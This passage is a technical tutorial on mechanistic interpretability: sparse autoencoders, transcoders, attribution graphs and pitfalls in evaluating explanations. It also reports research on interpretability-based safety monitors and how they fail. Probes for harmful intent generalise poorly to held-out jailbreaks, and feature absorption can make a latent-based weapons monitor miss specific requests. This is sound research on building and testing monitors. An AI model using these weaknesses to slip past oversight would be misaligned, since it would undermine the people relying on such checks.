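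The first term keeps the copy accurate. The second pushes most activations to zero, so that each vector becomes a sum of a few directions. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active directions but makes the copy less accurate. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty to almost nothing by making $f_i$ very small and $d_i$ very large.

### A decomposition by hand

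Suppose an invented model has two dimensions, and the dictionary has three directions: $(1, 0)$ for French text, $(0, 1)$ for legal text and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for recipes. The constants are zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Two different lists rebuild the activation $(3, 4)$ exactly:

| List of latents | Reconstruction error | Sum of activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| French at 3, legal at 4 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
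| Recipe at 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The penalty favours the recipe. If the text is a French contract, this answer is wrong, but the reconstruction is still perfect and so doesn't reveal the error. The method assumes that the list with fewer and smaller activations is usually the true one.

The penalty also makes latent activations too low. If the recipe latent has activation $c$, the loss is $(5 - c)^2 + 0.5c$, which is smallest at $c = 4.75$. Without the penalty, it would be smallest at $c = 5$.

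The TopK variant, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied to language models in 2024, avoids this. It drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

If the encoder in the example uses the same three directions as the decoder, its outputs are 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, only the recipe latent stays active, and it keeps its full value of 5. The researcher now chooses the number of active latents directly, but every token gets the same number, whether its content is simple or complicated.

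### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of text, then tried the method on it. They collected 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors and used them to train autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They examined one autoencoder with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. The share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. No single neuron responds to Arabic this specifically. The neuron that tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

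To test whether the model uses this direction, the team set the latent to zero while the model processed Arabic text, and its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its maximum, and the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on the model's outputs, so its training could not have selected the direction for these effects.

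Arabic script is an easy case because software can recognise it. For a fairer sample, one author rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, but an automated test gave a similar result. Given an explanation of a latent, Claude was right 74% of the time about which tokens the latent makes more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

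The team also tested the dictionary by replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the MLP did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. One of the largest dictionaries recovered 94.5%. The team warns against reading the first figure as "79% understood", because explaining the rest may take far more latents than explaining the first part did.

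### Pythia and the apostrophe

The MLP in a one-layer model affects the output almost directly, so its latents are unusually easy to check. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied deeper models, mainly the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had GPT-4 explain each latent and scored the explanations by simulation, as OpenAI had done for neurons. On average, the latents scored higher than individual coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the final one.

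They then returned to the task of choosing between two names. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence, and on a copy with a different indirect object, and moved a chosen set $F$ of latents to their values from the copy:

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{f}_j - f_j)\, d_j$$

Here $\bar{f}_j$ is the latent's activation on the copy. The researchers had to change fewer latents than principal components (the directions of greatest variation in the data) to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the copy. The formula is also a good template for beginners because it edits only the chosen latents and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

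Some latents were very specific. One fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token. It didn't fire on every apostrophe, because other latents covered those in words such as "we'll" and "don't".

### Labels and ready-made dictionaries

Nobody can read through 100,000 latents, so published dictionaries mostly come with machine-written labels, like those GPT-4 wrote for Pythia. Testing every label by simulation takes a lot of compute. Fuzzing is a test that needs less. Researchers mark certain tokens in a text, give a language model the latent's label, and ask it whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

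Labels vary a lot in quality, so a published label is best treated as a first guess. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another label, "actions performed by a subject or object", was no help, scoring −0.11.

Newcomers can use these dictionaries without training their own. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), Google has released sparse autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that each autoencoder for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model. Neuronpedia lets users browse latents. By mid-2026 it also listed autoencoders for newer open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5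 and Olmo 3. Neuronpedia advises newcomers to begin with its demonstration of the original Gemma Scope, which has more material for beginners.

SAELens, a free Python library, loads an autoencoder from two names. Google's instructions give the example of the release `gpt2-small-res-jb` and the location `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. This is the residual stream of GPT-2 small as it enters the ninth layer, since the code counts from zero. A first experiment could go like this:

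1. Run GPT-2 small on "The capital of France is" and save the residual stream at that location.
2. Pass the vector at " France" through the encoder and list the ten most active latents.
3. Read passages that activate each latent, including weak ones, and write down a guess before looking at the published label.
4. Subtract $f_i d_i$ from the stream for one latent, let the run continue, and measure the change in the logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome".
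5. In a separate run, replace the whole vector with the copy $\hat{x}$. If this changes the answer more than step 4 did, the dictionary is missing something that matters for this prompt.

### Dead, split and absorbed latents

Some latents are "dead", meaning they never fire. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues found 168 that were inactive on all 100 million examples they checked, and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. A dead latent does not affect the reconstruction, so training does little to change it. The team regularly reset such latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

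Latents also split as the dictionary grows. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent covered base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, three covered it: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode into ordinary text. The division between letters and digits reflects the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token. After a single-digit token, the next token can't be a digit, so the digit latent lowers the model's predictions for digits. Splitting can reveal real distinctions, but it also means that the number of base64 features in a model depends on the size of the dictionary.

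Absorption is harder to notice. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues studied latents that seem to detect the first letter of a word. One latent fires on words that begin with S, but not on " short". The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" are two directions at right angles, both active at strength 1. Using one latent for each adds 2 to the penalty. A single latent that points halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which adds only about 1.41. Training therefore favours a latent for " short" that also represents its first letter, and the general latent does not fire on that word.

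The general latent's top examples look perfect, so a reader wouldn't suspect the gap. A monitor based on a latent for requests about weapons could similarly miss requests about one particular weapon. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones so that the general latents have to work without the specific ones. Google DeepMind's researchers regard it as substantial progress on absorption.

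### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed gives a different dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their transformer from different seeds and made a dictionary for each. They paired every latent in the first dictionary with the latent in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic latent had a close counterpart (0.91), but many others did not.

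The underlying models also differed in that comparison. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. Only about 30% of the roughly 131,000 latents in one dictionary reappeared in another. A dictionary is therefore one possible way of dividing up the activations, and a concept missing from one may appear in another. Researchers whose conclusions depend on a particular latent should look for it in a second dictionary.

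### High scores from a network that has learned nothing

If autoencoders recover what a model has learned, they should do badly on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. They then trained TopK autoencoders on the trained and randomized models, had a language model label 100 latents from each, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

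In the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, and common measures of reconstruction were often similar too. The gap was wider in the smallest model. The fuzzing score can detect some failures, since the labels scored near chance when the team gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, even for a repeated token such as " file".

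A random network still receives the same vector whenever it reads " file", and traces of that vector survive the random layers. A latent that detects those traces is easy to label. To check how many latents were this simple, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. $H$ is 0 for a latent that fires only on " file", and about 2.3 for one equally active on ten tokens. In the trained models, $H$ rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, $H$ tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

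So the common scores show that a label predicts when a latent fires, but not that the firing depends on anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many latents that responded to single tokens and others that they couldn't interpret. This objection also applies less to their causal tests, because a random network makes no useful predictions of Arabic that an ablation could worsen.

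Good reconstruction can mislead in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of those features.

### Autoencoders against linear probes

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, some researchers judge autoencoders by whether they help with a practical task. One task that looked promising was detecting a property from few or messy examples, because a probe that combines 768 or more raw coordinates can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. A probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

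In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea using the activations of Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they found the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a simple classifier to the top 16 or 128.

They then imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new examples. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and scored slightly worse on average than one who had only five standard methods. Having more options can hurt when one of them does best on the validation data by luck. Autoencoders also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They did worse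 than ordinary logistic regression when the training data was mislabelled or the test data differed from the training data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task more relevant to safety. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Others only looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The team tested the probes on jailbreaks it had kept out of the training data.

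A linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

These comparisons may not be a fair test of the dictionaries. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued that even a perfect decomposition might not produce better probes. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few readable concepts, and that could be false no matter how good the autoencoder is. The model also may not use the concept of "harmful intent" as the test's designers define it.

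Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's copy $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation, and it too did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. Being limited to a few latents can't explain this result, because the probe could use every direction in the copy, so the autoencoder must have lost information about harmful intent.

### What autoencoders are still good for

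Because an autoencoder needs no labelled examples, it can reveal something that nobody had considered. For example, Smith and colleagues found that the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts included some for formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The two sets of prompts came from sources with different punctuation, so the team cleaned up the data before running the comparison.

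Latents can also help remove a known shortcut. Marks describes a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies on gender to do so. A researcher can read the labels of the latents that influence the classifier and switch off those about gender, without collecting data in which gender and profession are unrelated.

In both cases, simpler methods have since done well. Kantamneni and colleagues found the dataset flaws with ordinary probes, and deleting gendered words from the biographies works surprisingly well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the work on the 113 tasks, describes promising results that repeatedly vanished once the team looked hard for a strong baseline. An autoencoder is therefore most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which the researcher then tests by other means. Before working on latents for a week, a beginner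 could take an hour to check whether a probe or a word search answers the same question.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model. To explain how the model gets from one place to the next, researchers can use a transcoder, which has the same structure but a different target. It reads the MLP's input $h$ and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$\text{MLP}(h) \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

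Here $e_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ reads from the stream, and $d_i$ is the direction it writes. The transcoder can replace the MLP, using sparse latents instead of neurons.

This makes connections between layers easy to calculate. If latent $i$ writes $f_i d_i$ to the stream and a later latent $j$ reads the stream along $e_j$, then $i$ contributes

$$a_{i \to j} = f_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

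to the input of $j$, leaving normalisation aside. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. With an ordinary autoencoder, the path from one layer's latents to the next would run through the MLP's thousands of neurons, and the connection would change with every input. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues, who studied transcoders in 2024, found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

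### An attribution graph for Dallas

An attribution graph combines these contributions for a single prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position and the most likely next tokens. The edges are the contributions $a_{i \to j}$. When information moves between positions, the calculation also includes the attention head's matrix $W_O W_V$ and its attention weight between those positions on this prompt. "Error" nodes represent what the transcoders did not reproduce. Software then removes weak nodes and edges, because the full graph is too large to read.

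One widely used example comes from Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers " Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas feed latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to drive a group that promotes " Austin". The model seems to identify Texas as an intermediate step, although the prompt never names the state.

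An edge shows how much one latent contributes to another's activation. In an invented example, a Texas latent has an activation of 6 and its dot product with an "Austin" latent is 0.5, so it contributes 3. If a latent for capitals adds 2 and the constant is −1, the Austin latent has an activation of 4. Without the Texas latent, it would be 1. The real test is to intervene on the model. Replacing the Texas latents with California latents from a prompt about Oakland makes Gemma answer " Sacramento".

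The graph covers one prompt, and the model might answer another question about capitals in a different way. The basic method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to those positions. Large error nodes mean that part of the answer came from something the latents don't describe.

Learners can make such graphs themselves with circuit-tracer, an open library from Anthropic that generates and prunes them. Neuronpedia supports it for Gemma 3 and other models. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, points to a two-part video course for beginners and to open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can write to several later layers, which shortens the graph when a model repeats the same information across layers. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool that also traces attention.

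### Training a model with few connections

Researchers use autoencoders and transcoders to interpret a model after training. They have also tried to train models that are easier to interpret from the start. Bricken and colleagues first tried to make the activations sparse, in some cases letting only one neuron fire at a time. That limit rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

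They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token after A but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings.

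Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model it didn't need.

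In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and a person can follow every connection involved. One MLP neuron in the first layer detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the output.

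Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. However, a sparse model needs far more computing power to reach the same ability as an ordinary one. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method also explains only the new sparse model, not an existing one such as GPT-2 small, although the researchers report early attempts to connect the two. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for one of their models.

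### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition applies to a model that already exists, but splits its weights instead of its activations. The aim is to write all the weights $\theta$ as a sum of components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's weights into components, with three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each one should be simple. A researcher can then test which components the network uses on a prompt by removing some and checking whether the output stays the same.

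The toy network that packed five features into two dimensions illustrates the idea. It computes $h = Wx$, where $W$ has one column per feature. Let $P_i$ be a copy of $W$ with every column except the $i$th set to zero, so that the five copies add up to $W$. When only feature 3 is active, $h$ is the third column multiplied by $x_3$, so the network doesn't need the other four components on that input. Braun and colleagues' method recovered components of this kind from the trained weights, without prior information about what the features were.

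An autoencoder can pick up a pattern that exists only in the data, as the experiments with random transformers showed. Weight components have to add up to the network itself, so they are less likely to reflect only the data. But the first method for finding these components took a lot of computing power and was very sensitive to its settings. A second method from the same group, stochastic parameter decomposition, was more stable and handled somewhat larger toy networks. In these 2025 experiments, the researchers knew the right answer in advance and could check whether the method had found it, which they would not be able to do with a language model.

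## How can one tell whether an explanation is right?

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a language model works, so researchers have to judge a proposed explanation by how well it holds up in experiments. A wrong explanation can pass a reasonable test, and researchers have documented several ways this happens.

### One coordinate, three meanings

Top-activating examples can mislead when they all come from one collection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this with BERT, a Google language model that produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence. They listed the sentences with the highest values of coordinate 221 of this vector in different collections. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about characters taking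 out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were randomly chosen sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for BERT's coordinates and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, but they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions. Coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

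Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text occupies its own region of the space, so the group of similar sentences farthest along a given direction differs between collections.

These coordinates belong to BERT's final output and are more like coordinates of the residual stream than MLP neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally misleading. For either kind, a researcher can guard against the error by reading examples from several kinds of text and comparing them with examples for random directions.

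### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Interventions can mislead too, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed for patches along a single direction. Such a patch changes an activation $h_B$ only along a direction $v$ of length 1, using the value from another run, $h_A$:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It computes three hidden numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, from an input $x$, and outputs $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal travels through $h_3$. The first number, $h_1$, is "disconnected" because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. Changing $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is always 0, so it is "dormant".

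Suppose a researcher now patches along the direction that mixes the first two, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has this effect because it takes the difference between the runs from a number that doesn't affect the output and writes it into one the network doesn't normally use. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

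Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They looked for the signal that steers the name movers away from one position, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They searched in the ninth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A drop of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

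| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results roughly agree. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and patching all the neurons slightly helps the right answer. The MLP has many disconnected directions because its output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input space have no effect on the output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

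In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which their group developed. They reject the word "illusion" because activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and a direction that includes some of this variation may still be a real part of the representation. They also point out that patching the MLP direction switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in some of their own work. In their view, DAS had failed to find anything there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the logit difference is large for a single component, because several components often share a signal.

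Wu and colleagues also tried the test on $h_3$, the number the toy network actually uses. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8, so this genuine direction seems to fail the test. But this result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would widen the gap, but the patched hidden numbers are then $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, which give an output of 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one line in this network affects the output, so the network is too simple to show whether the test is reliable.

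The comparison with the whole MLP is harder to dismiss. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, either the rest of the component normally cancels that direction's effect or the model doesn't use the direction. A researcher who patched only the direction would miss the discrepancy.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the weights there. If they edit one layer and the model then completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", that layer seems to be the right place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) warn that a successful edit alone doesn't show that the edit had to be made in that layer, that the layer was the best choice, or that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger. According to Makelov and colleagues,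 Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. Locating a fact therefore doesn't show which layer to edit.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. The editing method adds a simple term to an MLP's output weights:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a b^\top$$

The MLP then adds the vector $a$ to its output, scaled by how strongly its activation points along $b$. This is close to what a patch along one direction does, so it can also work through a dormant pathway.

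To test this in GPT-2 XL, they approximated such edits with interventions on a single direction. They scored each intervention by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved, so a rise from 2% to 51% would score 0.5. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001.

If editing a model changes its answer, the knowledge behind the original answer may still be there. This matters to someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge, though someone who only wants a different answer may not care how the edit works.

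### One circuit, several scores

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness score, such as the 87% of the logit difference that the 26-head circuit for choosing a name recovered. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores are highly sensitive to details of the ablation. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

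- the level of detail, such as heads or individual neurons
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

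The second choice, whether to ablate whole heads or individual connections, can change the score. Suppose head A produces a logit difference of 3.0, sending 2.0 through head B and 1.0 straight to the output. A researcher proposes a circuit that includes both heads but lists only the route through B. Ablating every head outside the circuit leaves A's direct route intact, so the circuit scores 100%. If the researcher instead ablates every unlisted connection, that route is cut and the score falls to 67%. The 87% figure comes from ablating whole heads, although the team had described the circuit in terms of connections.

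The replacement value also affects the score. If a researcher uses zeros instead of averages over similar sentences, the circuit must also supply what those sentences share, such as the expectation that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit. They ask for more precise claims but don't prescribe one correct ablation. A score of 87%, for example, is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

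### Several explanations for one network

Even if everyone agreed on the test, more than one explanation might pass. The Clock and Pizza algorithms came from two different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network has only one explanation. They trained networks on simple true-or-false functions, keeping the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

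One study found four kinds of ambiguity in explanations of a network's behaviour. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, and the same circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms could also match the network under intervention, and the same algorithm could match different subspaces of the network.

One circuit can have two interpretations. A unit whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes AND if "high" means true. If "high" means false, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the unit computes OR. The unit's inputs and output have the same values in both cases, so which interpretation is right depends on how the rest of the network uses them.

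These networks are tiny, so the result doesn't show how many rival explanations a language model's circuit has. But a larger network has more candidates, too many for researchers to list. Researchers usually stop at the first circuit that passes, so a good score shows only that the circuit is one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Uniqueness may not matter for some purposes. A monitor, for example, needs an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour, and two rivals might do that equally well.

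### Checks that catch these errors

The most direct check is to try a method on a model whose mechanism is already known. A researcher can write a short program, compile it into a transformer's weights, and see whether the method recovers the program. But compiled weights may be tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may not work on trained models. For *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to follow a known circuit for the name-completion task. They measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

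The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings scored 0.44. Actually patching every connection scored only 0.28, even though it measures each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this method too few examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

When the mechanism is unknown, a researcher can still compare an explanation with a random baseline. Researchers have found some tests too easy this way. Latents from untrained transformers received good labels, random directions in BERT had interpretable examples, and a patch succeeded in an MLP with random weights. For a circuit, the natural baseline is a random set of equally many components.

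Testing an explanation on held-out prompts helps show whether it fits only the examples used to find it. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They found that distributed alignment search (DAS) could overfit when its training sentences contained only a few names.

It also helps to write down a prediction before running the test, because a researcher who sees the results first can usually find some way to make them fit the explanation. A prediction is especially useful if a rival explanation contradicts it. The one-circle test by Zhong and colleagues, for example, was informative because the Clock and Pizza formulas predicted different results.

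### A shared benchmark

Researchers often test a new method on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which makes methods hard to compare. MIB gives them fixed tasks, fixed pairs of prompts and a hidden test set. In the name-completion task, the hidden set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The other tasks are arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, a simple one about the colours of objects and one about school science. MIB includes the multiple-choice tasks partly because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them. The open models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-2 small is good only at the name-completion task.

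One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It measures the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. To avoid judging a method at one arbitrary circuit size, Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. With $k$ as the share of connections kept, they summarise the results in two ways:

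$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit performs the task better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuit behaves more like the full model. The difference matters when a circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. If such a circuit reaches $f = 1.2$, the extra 0.2 improves its CPR but counts as an error in its CMD.

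The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs and scores connections instead of components. On the name task in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Plain attribution patching of connections also scored 0.03 when it used activations from the paired prompts, but 0.29 when it used average activations.

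The benchmark ablates with activations from paired prompts, so it favours methods that do the same. On the model with the known circuit, the version that used averages did slightly better than the one that used paired prompts, at 0.78 against 0.73. The results come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Miller and colleagues' warning that a score depends partly on the choice of ablation.

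The benchmark's other part tests claims about what an activation represents. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables and proposes where the model stores one of them. For addition, the variable might be the carried digit. The benchmark runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, so the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. It then runs the model on 17 + 25, replacing the proposed part of the activations with the values from 30 + 47. If the model also outputs 32, that is evidence for the proposal.

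DAS did best overall, as expected, since it was the only method that trained its directions on the proposed algorithm. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activations' ordinary coordinates. For the position of the right answer in the easier science questions, agreement in the best layer of Gemma 2 2B was 88% using DAS, 80% using selected coordinates and 70% using autoencoder features. None of the methods gave convincing evidence of a carried 1. Mueller and colleagues say the models may not use one, or may represent it in a way that none of the methods can detect.

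Barez and colleagues list several narrower benchmarks alongside MIB. AxBench tests how well methods steer a model towards a concept, RAVEL tests whether methods can separate attributes such as a city's country and language, and SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

A single benchmark score can't cover everything a good explanation needs. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions:

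| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of ablation |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of prompts on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts |
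| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance after ablating them, and after ablating everything else |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour on new inputs |

Causal validity consists of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. In an invented example, a model's logit difference is 3.0. Ablating a proposed set of heads lowers it by 2.4, to 0.6, so the necessity score is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$. Ablating everything except those heads leaves it at 2.7, so the sufficiency score is $2.7/3.0 = 0.9$. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If ablating the heads also changes two control behaviours by 0.3 each, specificity is $2.4/(2.4 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.8$.

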